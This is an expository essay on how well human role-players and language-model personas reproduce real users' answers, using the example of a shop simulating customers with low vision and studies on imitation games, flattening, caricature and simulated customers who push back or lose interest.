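In *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021), eight blind people and eight sighted people who had little contact with blind people imagined crossing a road at traffic lights and described their thoughts aloud, once as themselves and once as a member of the other group. The researchers then showed written versions of all 32 accounts, one at a time, to 221 judges and asked whether each was genuine.

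One blind person with a guide dog described listening to the traffic while approaching a junction and speeding up or slowing down to arrive at the right moment. Cars going straight ahead in the nearest lane protect this person from cars turning left. Before stepping out, the person waves a hand forward to show drivers that they are about to cross. A sighted person pretending to be blind also described listening to the traffic, but said more about the beeps and spoken countdowns at crossings, and mentioned feeling for the road markings with a cane. The pretender's account is plausible, but it doesn't mention anything like using one line of cars for protection from another.

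Arsal and colleagues scored the judges with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of genuine accounts that judges call genuine, and F is the share of pretended accounts that they call genuine. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A score of 0 means judges can't tell genuine accounts from pretended ones. These judges were generally ready to believe the accounts, and the measure separates that readiness from the ability to tell them apart.

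| Judges | d′ for sighted people pretending to be blind | d′ for blind people pretending to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 136 sighted people with little contact with blind people | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |

If judges favour neither "genuine" nor "pretended" as an answer, a d′ of 0.94 means they are right about 68 per cent of the time, and a d′ of 0.24 means about 55 per cent. Blind judges could therefore often recognise a sighted pretender, but far from always.

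Judges were worse at spotting pretenders whose sight was like their own. Sighted judges were significantly worse than blind judges at recognising sighted people pretending to be blind, and blind judges could not reliably recognise blind people pretending to be sighted. A sighted judge and a sighted pretender probably have similar ideas about how blind people cross a road, so the judge overlooks some of the pretender's mistakes. Shared errors like this can also make a simulation agree with role-players. If the shop's sighted developers find the crowdworkers' chats realistic, that is weak evidence that customers with low vision would.

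The mobility specialists had taught blind people to get around for an average of 13 years. They scored higher than the other sighted judges when judging sighted pretenders, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 39 specialists, the study could have missed a modest advantage. Still, the result suggests that the shop shouldn't rely on a specialist to notice everything a customer with low vision would find odd.

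These results partly contradict Collins, because sighted judges recognised blind pretenders more often than chance. Arsal and colleagues suggest that lifelong conversation with sighted people may not make up for never having seen. That would support the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued against Collins that people can't really understand an activity they can't carry out. But each group had only eight pretenders, and the blind ones always gave their genuine account first, while the sighted ones always pretended first. The task also concerned something that people do very differently with and without sight. In Collins's experiments, judges made up their own questions, and sighted people may not know which questions would expose someone who has never seen.

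In both studies, sighted people were poor at pretending to be blind, which is the case that matters most to the shop. They may be somewhat better at playing someone with low vision, who still sees something, but neither study tested that.

### Passing and answering as members do

Pretenders who pass may still not answer as members do as a group, because a judge reads one pretender's answers at a time and decides whether a member could have given them. Suppose the shop asks what people do when a message from the agent is too long to read comfortably. Among customers with low vision, 40 per cent enlarge the text, 30 per cent have software read it aloud, 20 per cent ask someone for help and 10 per cent give up. If every role-player says they would enlarge the text, they could all pass, because that is an ordinary answer. But a test with these role-players would never include a customer who gives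 up.

A high pass rate can also come from variety within the target group. Evans and colleagues explain that if members' experiences are all alike, the pretender has to give exactly the right answer, but if they vary a lot, many answers will seem plausible. They expected men and women to pass as each other fairly easily, both for this reason and because the two have so much contact. People with low vision differ in their eyesight, age, work and devices, so role-players might pass as one of them without knowing much about any of them.

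Whether someone passes also depends on what the judges expect. Evans and colleagues ran 84 games in which men pretended to be women or women pretended to be men. They found that members of each group shared expectations about how to talk about being a man or a woman, and that these expectations were typically narrower than what individual members did. A pretender could therefore pass by meeting the expectations, while a member with unusual experiences might seem less authentic. Something similar happened to the physicist whom two judges took for Collins.

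In 36 of these games, teams of two or three people played each role. Pretenders passed less often when teams produced the questions and the members' answers. Evans and colleagues had expected this, partly because members who have to agree on an answer leave out unusual experiences. Similarly, if the shop asked a panel of customers with low vision to agree on how customers like them use a chat window, their answer might omit what one of them does differently, even though everyone on the panel belongs to the target group.

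To find out whether role-players answer as members do, the shop has to compare the two sets of answers directly, including how often each answer occurs.

### Trying out a disability

Some training programmes have people simulate a disability, for instance by using a wheelchair or crutches, which gives them experiences they couldn't get from a written profile. According to *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs*, participants who run into inaccessible places commonly report anger, fear, frustration, helplessness and embarrassment. The evidence on whether these programmes improve attitudes towards disabled people is mixed.

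Like sighted people in blindfolds, these participants haven't had time to learn how to cope. Role-players who had just tried out an impairment might therefore play the customer as more helpless and upset than most real customers are.

The physical side of a simulation can instead understate a group's difficulties. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, sighted people who read through a digital filter were faster than people with low vision. If the shop gave its role-players a similar filter, they could have less trouble reading the agent's messages than people with low vision do, and still complain about them more.

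### Participants who only claim to belong

Some people pretend without being asked to. In four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, Chandler and Paolacci (2017, *Lie for a Dime*) found that a substantial number of participants misrepresented details such as their demographic group or the products they owned to qualify for a study. Some knew the requirements because the study stated them, while others worked them out after being turned away or from experience with similar studies.

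When the target group is rare, most recruits can be impostors even if few people lie. Suppose 2 per cent of the workers on a website have low vision and say so, and 5 per cent of the others falsely claim to have it. Out of 1,000 workers, 20 qualify and 49 are impostors (5 per cent of 980), so 71 per cent of the recruits are impostors. If half of the workers had low vision and 5 per cent of the others lied, less than 5 per cent of the recruits would be impostors.

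Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* describes a study that measured how often people lied to take part in paid research. When nothing depended on the answer, 52.2 per cent of respondents said they had recently had a flu vaccination. When researchers offered $5 to people who had been vaccinated, 63.1 per cent said they had. The extra 10.9 points must come from the 47.8 per cent who would otherwise have said no, so about 23 per cent of them lied (10.9 ÷ 47.8). When only unvaccinated people could take part, about 11 per cent of vaccinated people lied. Offering $10 or $20 did not consistently increase the lying.

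Asking for proof can reveal how often people falsely claim to qualify for a study. Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a Mechanical Turk study for people who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses. Almost 900 workers started it, but all except 33 dropped out when they had to provide a screenshot. Some who left may have qualified but not wanted to bother or to reveal their account.

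Impostors don't necessarily distort the results. Penn LDI's *payment lying and research eligibility* reports that the researchers in the flu study saw no evidence that lying about eligibility affected people's answers to later questions. Someone who has lied about a vaccination can still answer unrelated questions truthfully, but someone who has lied about having low vision has to invent answers to questions about living with it.

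Data that seems to come from group members can then consist largely of impostors' imitations. Suppose 10 per cent of real customers with low vision mention a magnifying glass and 60 per cent of impostors do. In a sample where 71 per cent are impostors, about 46 per cent of participants will mention one. A simulated customer that mentions a magnifying glass half the time will seem to match people with low vision, but its rate is much closer to that of the impostors. The shop could reduce this risk by asking about eyesight among many other questions, without revealing which answer qualifies someone to take part.

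### Exaggerated differences between groups, lost differences within them

A role-player is most likely to exaggerate when the instructions name a group and she knows little else about the person she is playing. Her only way to show that she is playing someone else is then to act out what she thinks makes the group different. Exaggeration should matter less for behaviour that has little to do with the group, such as giving an order number.

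Exaggerating the differences between groups also hides how much they overlap. In the study by Graham and colleagues, real conservatives gave harm an average rating of 3.43 for its relevance to right and wrong, and real liberals gave it 4.00, but ratings varied a lot within each group. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen conservative has about a 32 per cent chance of rating harm higher than a randomly chosen liberal does. For an imitated conservative and an imitated liberal, the chance is about 18 per cent. The imitations leave out many of the conservatives who care more about harm than the average liberal does.

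Sighted people pretending to be blind also wrote street-crossing accounts that were shorter and varied less in length than genuine ones. Their accounts averaged 184 words, with a standard deviation of 45, while genuine accounts by blind people averaged 338 words, with a standard deviation of 127. When blind people pretended to be sighted, however, their accounts were about as long as genuine ones and varied slightly more in length. Each group had only eight people, so chance may have affected these figures considerably.

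Role-players can also vary as much as real people do, but for different reasons. Across the ten moral scores, answers given as a typical conservative had an average standard deviation of 1.00, compared with 0.88 for conservatives' own answers. Part of that variation came from disagreement between liberals, moderates and conservatives about what conservatives are like, which isn't evidence of how real conservatives differ from one another. If the shop finds that its role-players send 4 to 12 messages before giving up, just as customers with low vision do, it still needs to check why. The customers may differ because only some have software that reads messages aloud, while the role-players differ only in how patient they imagine a 70-year-old to be.

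## Do language models sound like group members or like outsiders imitating them?

A language model that receives the kettle profile has learned from text written by people with low vision and from text others have written about them. Wang and colleagues found that when models spoke for some groups, including people with impaired vision, they often sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members.

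### 3,200 people and four models

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research. For each of 16 identities, 100 members spoke for themselves and 100 outsiders spoke as if they were members. The identities covered race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. The four models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller ones that anyone can download, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. Each model answered every question 100 times per identity, after an instruction such as "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America."

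People and models answered questions in their own words. One question was about what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Two more were about their opinions on the political topics where the groups differed most in a large election survey. For disability, these topics were immigration and climate change. The rest were annotation tasks, in which people label or rewrite text for researchers. Racial groups explained whether they found three messages offensive, and gender groups rephrased gloomy messages positively.

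### Measuring which group an answer resembles

The researchers first deleted words that name the identity, so that phrases like "as a woman" couldn't determine the result. They then measured similarity in six ways.

Two of the measures use the Jaccard distance, which compares the single words and two-word phrases in a pair of answers:

distance = 1 − (words and phrases in both answers) ÷ (words and phrases in either answer)

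If two answers contain 120 different words and phrases between them and share 30, the distance is 0.75. Two more measures use Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Measured this way, "I can't read labels" and "small print is a blur" could be close even though they share no words.

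Wang and colleagues used each distance in two ways. They averaged it over pairs of model and human answers, and they used it to find the human answer nearest to each model answer. Suppose that GPT-4 answers as a person with impaired vision. If the closest of the 100 members' answers is 0.30 away and the closest of the 100 imitations is 0.22 away, the model's answer is closer to the outsiders' answers. The researchers averaged these nearest distances over all 100 of the model's answers and tested whether the difference between the two groups was larger than chance would explain.

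The last two measures use ratings on a five-point scale, such as ratings of how challenging life seems in the answer. People rated their own answers, and GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers. One measure compares the average ratings of the two sets of answers. The other, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other.

Using several measures is sensible because each can mislead. Suppose three members rate their lives 1, 3 and 5, three outsiders all answer 4, and the model always answers 3. The model is exactly in the middle of the members' answers, but its average distance from them is 1.33 points, compared with 1 point from the outsiders' answers. Averaging distances over pairs favours the group whose answers vary less. The nearest-answer method would favour the members, because one of them also answered 3.

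### Results by type of question

Wang and colleagues asked four models what it is like to have each identity and compared the answers with people's on six measures, giving 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' than to group members' in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. They name no other identity for which this happened in more than half of the comparisons.

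The results were more mixed on the two political questions. Of the 48 comparisons for each identity, the models were closer to outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect was absent on the annotation tasks, where naming an identity made little difference to what people or models wrote.

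Responding as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentions "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" in one of its answers on immigration. A sighted person imagining such an answer might well think of this detail, but someone who has impaired vision may see no reason to bring it up.

The counts show how often the researchers detected a difference, not how large it was. They also aren't 24 or 48 independent pieces of evidence, because all six measures use the same answers. In many cases members and outsiders didn't differ significantly from each other, and where their answers are similar, it matters little which group a model resembles more.

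Some outsiders probably used a language model to write their answers, which would make those answers resemble the models'. One of the researchers read eight of the human samples, which did not include those for impaired vision, and judged that 8 of the 100 people imitating women had done this, but none of the women had. For non-binary people, the figures were 6 imitators and 2 members. Among men and Millennials, the members had used models more often than their imitators, and the models were not mostly closer to outsiders for either group. A few machine-written answers could strongly affect the nearest-answer measures, since they might be the closest match for many of a model's answers. They would affect the averages much less. The researchers left these answers in because they found no reliable way to remove them.

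The category of impaired vision is also broad, covering blindness, low vision and colour blindness. If many of the members were colour-blind while the outsiders and models answered as if they were blind, that alone would make the outsiders and models agree with each other. The shop's customers might then resemble the simulation either more or less closely than the average member in this study did.

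### Less variety than people

All four models also gave less varied answers than group members did, on every question and by nearly every measure. Wang and colleagues call this flattening. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. Part of that narrow range could come from how the answers were rated, since GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers while people rated their own. But the models' answers also varied less in wording and meaning.

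When the models answered as non-binary people, they often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Real people's answers varied more. One participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns." Similarly, if the shop's simulated customers with low vision all have the same trouble with the agent, the shop won't discover the other problems that real customers with low vision have.

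The researchers tried to increase variety by raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. At 1.4, up from the usual 1.0, GPT-4 used as many unusual words and phrases as people did, but only because it had begun to write nonsense. Its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way models learn to predict text, which rewards them for producing likely words. This explanation seems incomplete, because the usual training score, cross-entropy, is best when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60 per cent of writers say one thing and 40 per cent say another, a model that always gives the first answer scores worse than one that keeps the 60–40 split. Another possible cause is the later training that makes a model a helpful assistant. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*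 (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) reports that base models, which lack this later training, kept more variation in tone, moral judgement and political leaning.

### Is the training text to blame?

Wang and colleagues also suggest that models sound like outsiders because most online text doesn't state its author's race, gender or disability, and when a text does name a group, its author may well be an outsider. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants* by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), gives the example of autism, which outsiders have historically described in medical terms more often than autistic people have described it themselves. A model that learns what follows the words "a person with autism" would then learn mostly from outsiders.

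If this is right, a name should work better than a label, because authors' names often appear with what they write. The researchers replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers for Black men and Black women often moved closer to those of group members, though not all the way, and there were exceptions, such as Llama-2's answers for Black men. Names helped less for White men and White women. The shop can't use this remedy, because no name suggests that a person has low vision.

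The differences between groups fit the explanation only loosely. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so most text that names it comes from others, and that outsiders often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Both suggestions are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results and didn't count how many of the texts outsiders had written.

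The instruction to act out an identity might also explain why the models resemble the outsiders. Both received it, while the members answered as themselves. Anyone told to speak as a person with impaired vision has a reason to mention eyesight, whatever they have read. Graham and colleagues found that even liberals exaggerate when they play a typical liberal. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask members to act out their own identity and check whether the models' answers are closer to theirs than to the outsiders'.

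Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist as long as models learn from ordinary online text in the usual way. They make no claim about other training methods, such as labelling text with its author's identity or adding human feedback during the model's initial training on text.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The four models date from mid-2023, so the exact counts may not apply to current models. Later studies have tested parts of the finding on other models, but none of those described here repeated the comparison of free-text answers from members, outsiders and models.

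Kang and colleagues distinguish between a model that answers as a group member would and one that answers as outsiders think a member would. They used surveys where these answers differ, such as those asking Democrats and Republicans to rate each other's morality and intelligence. Among real people, one of the gaps between the parties' ratings was 1.63 points. The gap was only 0.05 when the base model Mistral-Small received each person's demographic details as a short list of questions and answers, and 1.02 when it received a long life story in the form of an interview written by a separate run of a language model.

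This is good evidence that a short profile can fail, but not that the model was imitating an outsider. People usually exaggerate the differences between parties, whereas a gap of 0.05 suggests that the model almost ignored the party label. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a similar result from a comparison with public opinion surveys. Replacing a person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and the changes didn't reliably bring the answers closer to the target group's.

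Longer profiles aren't always better, either. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated American elections using profiles with increasing amounts of model-written detail. The simplest profiles, which gave only facts such as age, sex, race and state, came closest to the real results. With free-form life descriptions written by Llama 3.1 70B, Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. If the shop asks a model to expand the kettle profile into a full biography, the extra detail may only add more of the model's own assumptions.

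Flattening has proved persistent. Kang and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method in which GPT-4o reasons about a life story before answering. It produced a gap of 1.26 points between the parties, close to the human gap, but the standard deviation within the groups was about 0.35, compared with 0.74 for humans. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that five models described marginalized gender and racial groups in less varied and possibly more stereotyped ways than other groups. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), choosing profiles to match the real distribution of personality traits solves neither flattening nor the resemblance to outsiders.

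### Measuring caricature without people

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a way to detect caricature that needs no human answers. To use it, the shop would have a model write three sets of messages:

- an ordinary customer returning a kettle
- a person with low vision, with no particular topic
- a customer with low vision returning a kettle

The first step is to train a classifier to distinguish the third set from the first. If it can't, the simulated customer with low vision writes like any other customer and isn't a caricature. If it can, the second step is to find the words that best separate the first set from the second, perhaps "refund" and "receipt" on one side and "blurry" and "magnifier" on the other. These words define a line from the topic to the identity, and Sentence-BERT gives each set an average position along it. The score is

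exaggeration = (c − a) ÷ (b − a)

where a, b and c are the positions of the first, second and third sets. A score of 0 means that the simulated customer writes like anyone returning a kettle. A score of 1 means that she writes like a person with low vision who has nothing else to talk about. If a is −0.2, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1, the score is 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues used this method to test GPT-4's simulations of 15 personas in online forum posts and interviews. Non-binary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas were among the most exaggerated in both settings, and 80-year-olds were among the most exaggerated in interviews. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. This is encouraging for the shop because returning a kettle is a very specific topic, but the study didn't include personas with low vision.

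An advantage of this score is that a simulation can't improve it by sharing a stereotype with role-players. But the score doesn't measure how real people behave. GPT-4's posts as a woman scored low even though they contained stereotypes, such as enthusiasm for a new vacuum cleaner. A real customer with low vision may mention her eyesight repeatedly because she can't read the return form, and the score would count this as exaggeration.

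### Predicting people who are too rational

A model can also resemble an outside observer when the profile names no group. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models predict people's choices in 9,831 problems involving gambles. One option might be a certain $5 and the other a 50 per cent chance of $7. The second is worth $3.50 on average, so someone who always maximizes the average payoff would take the $5.

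People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 and with people's choices at about 0.61. The results were similar when models chose as if they were participants. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions followed the rule less closely than people did (0.28) and also matched people's choices less well than before (0.48).

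Liu and colleagues then tested how models interpret other people's choices. In an earlier experiment, participants had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Taking one sweet instead of two others, for instance, suggests a strong liking. The participants' rankings were almost identical to those produced by assuming that the choosers were rational. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the participants' at 0.97. The model therefore matched people much better when interpreting others' choices than when making choices itself.

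The two experiments used different tasks, and Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the gambles. They cite a study in which people expected others to be less influenced by risk than they were, so human predictions might be wrong in the same direction as the models'. This kind of error could affect checks by judges as well as by role-players. If a simulated customer always picks the most valuable compensation, crowdworkers may find that realistic because they expect customers to be sensible, even though some real customers take whatever ends the chat soonest.

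Newer models may differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but that on questions about beliefs, advanced large models often gave rational answers where people show biases.

### When a role-player check rewards the error

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, compared members, human guesses and model guesses on the same scale. In a US election survey, Democrats and Republicans gave their own positions on issues such as health insurance, mostly on seven-point scales, and participants also said where they thought each party stood. The researchers asked six models the second question. They measured exaggeration with a number γ (gamma), defined by

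guess = real average + γ × (real average − other party's real average)

A γ of 0 means no exaggeration. The average γ was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models, so both tended to exaggerate, although γ varied widely between questions. Some of the apparent exaggeration may be accurate, because a party's official position can be more extreme than its voters' opinions.

Suppose, though, that the voters are the target group, that Republicans average 4.5 on some issue and that Democrats average 3.5. The average values of γ would then give these guesses for Republicans:

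| Source of the guess | γ | Guess | Distance from people's guess | Distance from real Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 4.94 | 0 | 0.44 |
| A perfectly accurate model | 0 | 4.50 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 5.09 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.39 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini | 1.66 | 6.16 | 1.22 | 1.66 |

A developer who checked the models against people's guesses would choose Llama 3 8B and rate the perfectly accurate model almost the same as GPT-4. The check detects the largest exaggerations, but it counts the error that the models share with people's guesses as correct.

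## What changes when people have their own goals and something to lose?

Even a crowdworker who has low vision would differ from the shop's customers, because she doesn't own the kettle. A customer who does own one may decide halfway through the chat that a $30 refund isn't worth the trouble. The crowdworker has instructions to get the refund, and she loses nothing if the agent refuses.

Liang Chen (2026) argues in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that the usual checks of simulated users can't show people losing interest, because researchers who assign a goal also assign the willingness to pursue it. A participant told to book a flight never really decides against flying. The simulated customer in τ-bench has the same limitation, because it stops only when it has what its instruction asks for. The people who replaced it in the studies by Zhou, Seshadri and their colleagues were also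 given their goals.

### Customers who could decide not to buy

To observe real willingness, Chen used 2,790 conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service. In each one, a language model tried to sell the service to a parent with an unmarried adult child. Payment records show that 793 parents paid. Chen cut off those conversations at the first payment so that later customer-service messages couldn't reveal the outcome.

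The comparison stops a conversation 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through the parent's messages. At each point, the simulator (Anthropic's Claude) receives the real conversation so far and a profile of the real parent, then writes the parent's next message. A language model then assigns each message, real or simulated, to one of five stages, numbered 0 to 4: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering and deciding.

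Across 374 conversations, the simulator overstated engagement by 0.40 stages on average for parents who never paid and by 0.09 for parents who did. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", which counts as resisting, while the simulated parent wrote "How much?", which counts as considering, three stages higher.

| Stage of the message | Non-buyers, real (%) | Non-buyers, simulated (%) | Buyers, real (%) | Buyers, simulated (%) |
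|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Considering | 21.9 | 40.1 | 33.7 | 46.6 |

Among non-buyers, 4.3 per cent of messages were in the deciding stage both in reality and in simulation, so the simulator did not produce false sales. But it produced the wrong number of people who refuse and the wrong number who weigh up the price.

The simulator's average error for buyers, whom Chen describes as almost exactly reproduced, was only 0.09 because larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The simulator overstated buyers' engagement by 0.20 at the first point and 0.28 at the second, then understated it by 0.20 at the third, when many real buyers were about to pay. For non-buyers, the overstatement grew from 0.25 to 0.43 to 0.50.

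The simulator's errors also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45.3 per cent of real parents and 75.2 per cent of simulated ones were considering the purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5 and 4.7 per cent. A developer who tested sales tactics on these simulated parents would conclude that pitching works much better than it does. The kettle shop could similarly overestimate how well it works to offer vouchers instead of refunds, because simulated customers may consider a voucher when real ones would close the chat.

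### Telling the simulator that it may lose interest

One remedy is to change the instructions. Chen told the simulator that real parents aren't always interested, and that it could stall, change the subject, be impatient or not answer. Across both groups, the simulator had overstated engagement by 0.24 of a stage. With the new instructions, it understated engagement by 0.04. The shortfall in non-buyers' resistance shrank from 11.6 percentage points to 1.7.

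But the simulator now made buyers too reluctant by 0.19 of a stage and still made non-buyers too keen by 0.10. The gap between the two errors was 0.29, almost unchanged from 0.30. Chen concludes that the simulator could now portray uninterested parents but couldn't identify which parents should be uninterested, and that better prompting can't solve this problem.

This conclusion may be too harsh, because the simulator has no information about which parents will pay. Ten parents might have identical conversations up to the point where five say they will pay (stage 4) and five say they aren't interested (stage 0). A perfect simulator that continued this conversation ten times would write five messages of each kind, but it couldn't match them to the right parents. Its average stage would be 2 for both groups, two stages too high for the non-buyers and two too low for the buyers. It would fail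 Chen's test badly even though it had reproduced the real parents' mix of answers exactly.

Some of the remaining gap is therefore unavoidable for any simulator that sees only the past. With the new instructions, the simulator's results are slightly too high for non-buyers and slightly too low for buyers, much as a good simulator of this kind would produce. But a simulator that ignores clues in the conversation could make the same errors, and Chen believes this is the cause. To distinguish the two, someone would have to work out how well a parent's next message can be predicted from the earlier ones, perhaps by training a model on the rest of the conversations.

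The evidence against the original simulator is stronger. It was too engaged across buyers and non-buyers combined, and not knowing who would buy doesn't explain that. About half of the sampled parents were buyers, compared with 28 per cent of all the parents, so a simulator that was right about parents in general should, if anything, have seemed too reluctant in this sample. As the table shows, it also resisted equally often whether it was continuing a buyer's conversation or a non-buyer's. Real non-buyers resisted more than real buyers, and what they had already written probably contained some signs of this.

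The study covers only one kind of sale in one country. The customers are parents acting for their children, in a culture where people often refuse indirectly, so other customers may lose interest in other ways. No person checked the stages that the language model assigned. When a model from another company, DeepSeek, assigned them, the gap between the groups was similar, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it. But both models might classify any curt message as resistance, even though a parent who replies "Busy" may pay the next day.

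Despite its title, the study doesn't measure walking away either. Chen compared simulated and real messages only at points where the real parent had written one. Parents who went silent are recorded as non-buyers, but nobody tested whether a simulated parent would have gone silent at the same point.

The study's main limitation for judging role-players is that it included none. If crowdworkers had continued the same conversations, they might have been as keen as the simulator or written "Busy" as often as real parents did. Chen gives a good reason to doubt role-players but doesn't show how much their replies would have differed from those of real parents.

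### Do simulated users push back like real ones?

People also have their own goals, and often their own opinions, when they talk to a chatbot at home. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. In each, the user had stated a position and the assistant had either clearly challenged or explicitly endorsed it. As in the matchmaking study, the simulator received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A language model then classified each message as pushback if it doubted or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's position.

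Among users who replied, 20.5 per cent pushed back after a challenge and 8.2 per cent after an endorsement. The main simulator, an OpenAI model called GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases. Huang subtracts one difference from the other:

(27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points

The score of −12.3 means that Luna reacted less than real users did to whether the assistant agreed with it. A simulator that was always 10 points too argumentative would score 0, because the excess would cancel out. This comparison also avoids the problem with buyers and non-buyers. The simulator reads the assistant's challenge or endorsement, so a perfect simulator could score 0.

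The size of the shortfall depends on what counts as pushing back. After a challenge, Luna said that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ...") in 21.2 per cent of its messages, compared with 5.7 per cent for real users. Many of these messages were another way of insisting. The shortfall is between 5 and 8 points if a third to a half of them count as pushback, and it disappears if all of them do.

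Luna's reactions depended much more on whether the assistant was right. The language model that had identified pushback also judged this, and the share of messages that pushed back came out as follows:

| | Assistant judged right (%) | Assistant judged wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, after a challenge | 19.3 | 23.8 |
| Luna, after a challenge | 21.1 | 48.8 |
| Real users, after an endorsement | 7.2 | 12.2 |
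| Luna, after an endorsement | 16.2 | 58.1 |

The last row covers cases where the assistant has agreed with a mistaken user. The simulated user then usually objects to its own opinion. For example, one real user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because crossing the edge takes forever while the hole evaporates in a finite time. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna explained what was wrong with it.

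This could make the shop's agent look better than it is. Suppose a customer wrongly believes she can return a used kettle after a year, and the agent wrongly agrees. A real customer has no reason to object, but a simulated customer who knows better may point out the mistake and give the agent a chance to correct itself.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came closer than Luna to distinguishing challenges from endorsements as real users do. Opus pushed back after 43.4 per cent of challenges and 23.6 per cent of endorsements. These rates are about twice those of real users, but the difference between them is at least as large. Showing Luna how real users had replied to similar messages made it push back less often overall, without making it more sensitive to the assistant's stance. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored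 a realistic difference between the two rates. But Luna still disputed 52 per cent of the challenges that were judged wrong, compared with 54 per cent before.

Huang's figures for real users apply to unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8 to 10 per cent of users pushed back. The challenges and endorsements also came from different conversations, so topic or length may explain part of the difference. Language models assigned all the labels, and the model that judged whether the assistant was right belongs to the same family as Luna. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 150 of the challenges instead, Luna still pushed back about twice as often against wrong challenges as against right ones (50 per cent and 25 per cent), but so did real users (27 per cent and 14 per cent).

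### Recruited callers and real callers

Neither of these studies had people play the users. Earlier research on telephone systems did, and compared them with real users. In Pittsburgh, an automated line called Let's Go gave bus times to the public at night and on weekends, when the transport authority's staff weren't answering. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) had 39 people from a local university call the same system from a laboratory. They gave each person three trips to ask about, such as going from the university to downtown by 7 pm. The researchers compared 102 of these calls with 200 from the public.

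The system found an answer in 80.7 per cent of the recruited callers' conversations and 67 per cent of the real callers', even though one of the recruited callers' three trips required a change of bus, which the system couldn't handle properly. Real callers interrupted the system more, asked for help more and pressed more telephone keys. Recruited callers used more words, stayed on the line for more turns and answered more of the system's yes/no questions. Ai and colleagues suggest that the recruited callers were more patient and tried harder.

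The real and recruited callers differed in more than their goals. The recruited callers used a landline in a quiet room, while real callers might be standing in the street. The system's first recording contained only background noise in 20 per cent of the real calls, compared with 2 per cent of the laboratory calls. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having a real goal from the effect of background noise.

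One difference does come from the assigned goals. Recruited callers often began with where they were leaving from or going to, because their task gave them that. Most real callers began with a route number, and many already knew which bus they wanted and only wanted to know when it would come. The researchers had given people a sensible goal that many real callers didn't have. The kettle shop could do the same by writing every profile about a return, when many of its customers only want to know where their parcel is.

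But Ai and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how often callers provided information, or in how often the system asked for or confirmed it. They conclude that a simulated caller trained only on the sequence of these actions might be much the same whichever group's calls were used. It would be less useful for studying interruptions, which real callers make more often.

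### When the best system changes

A developer may accept that recruited callers succeed too often if their calls still show which of several systems is best. The Spoken Dialog Challenge tested this on the same bus line in 2010. Black, Burger and colleagues (2011) report in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* that speech researchers from around the world first called four competing systems about trips they had been assigned. The three most stable systems then answered real calls for 14 days each.

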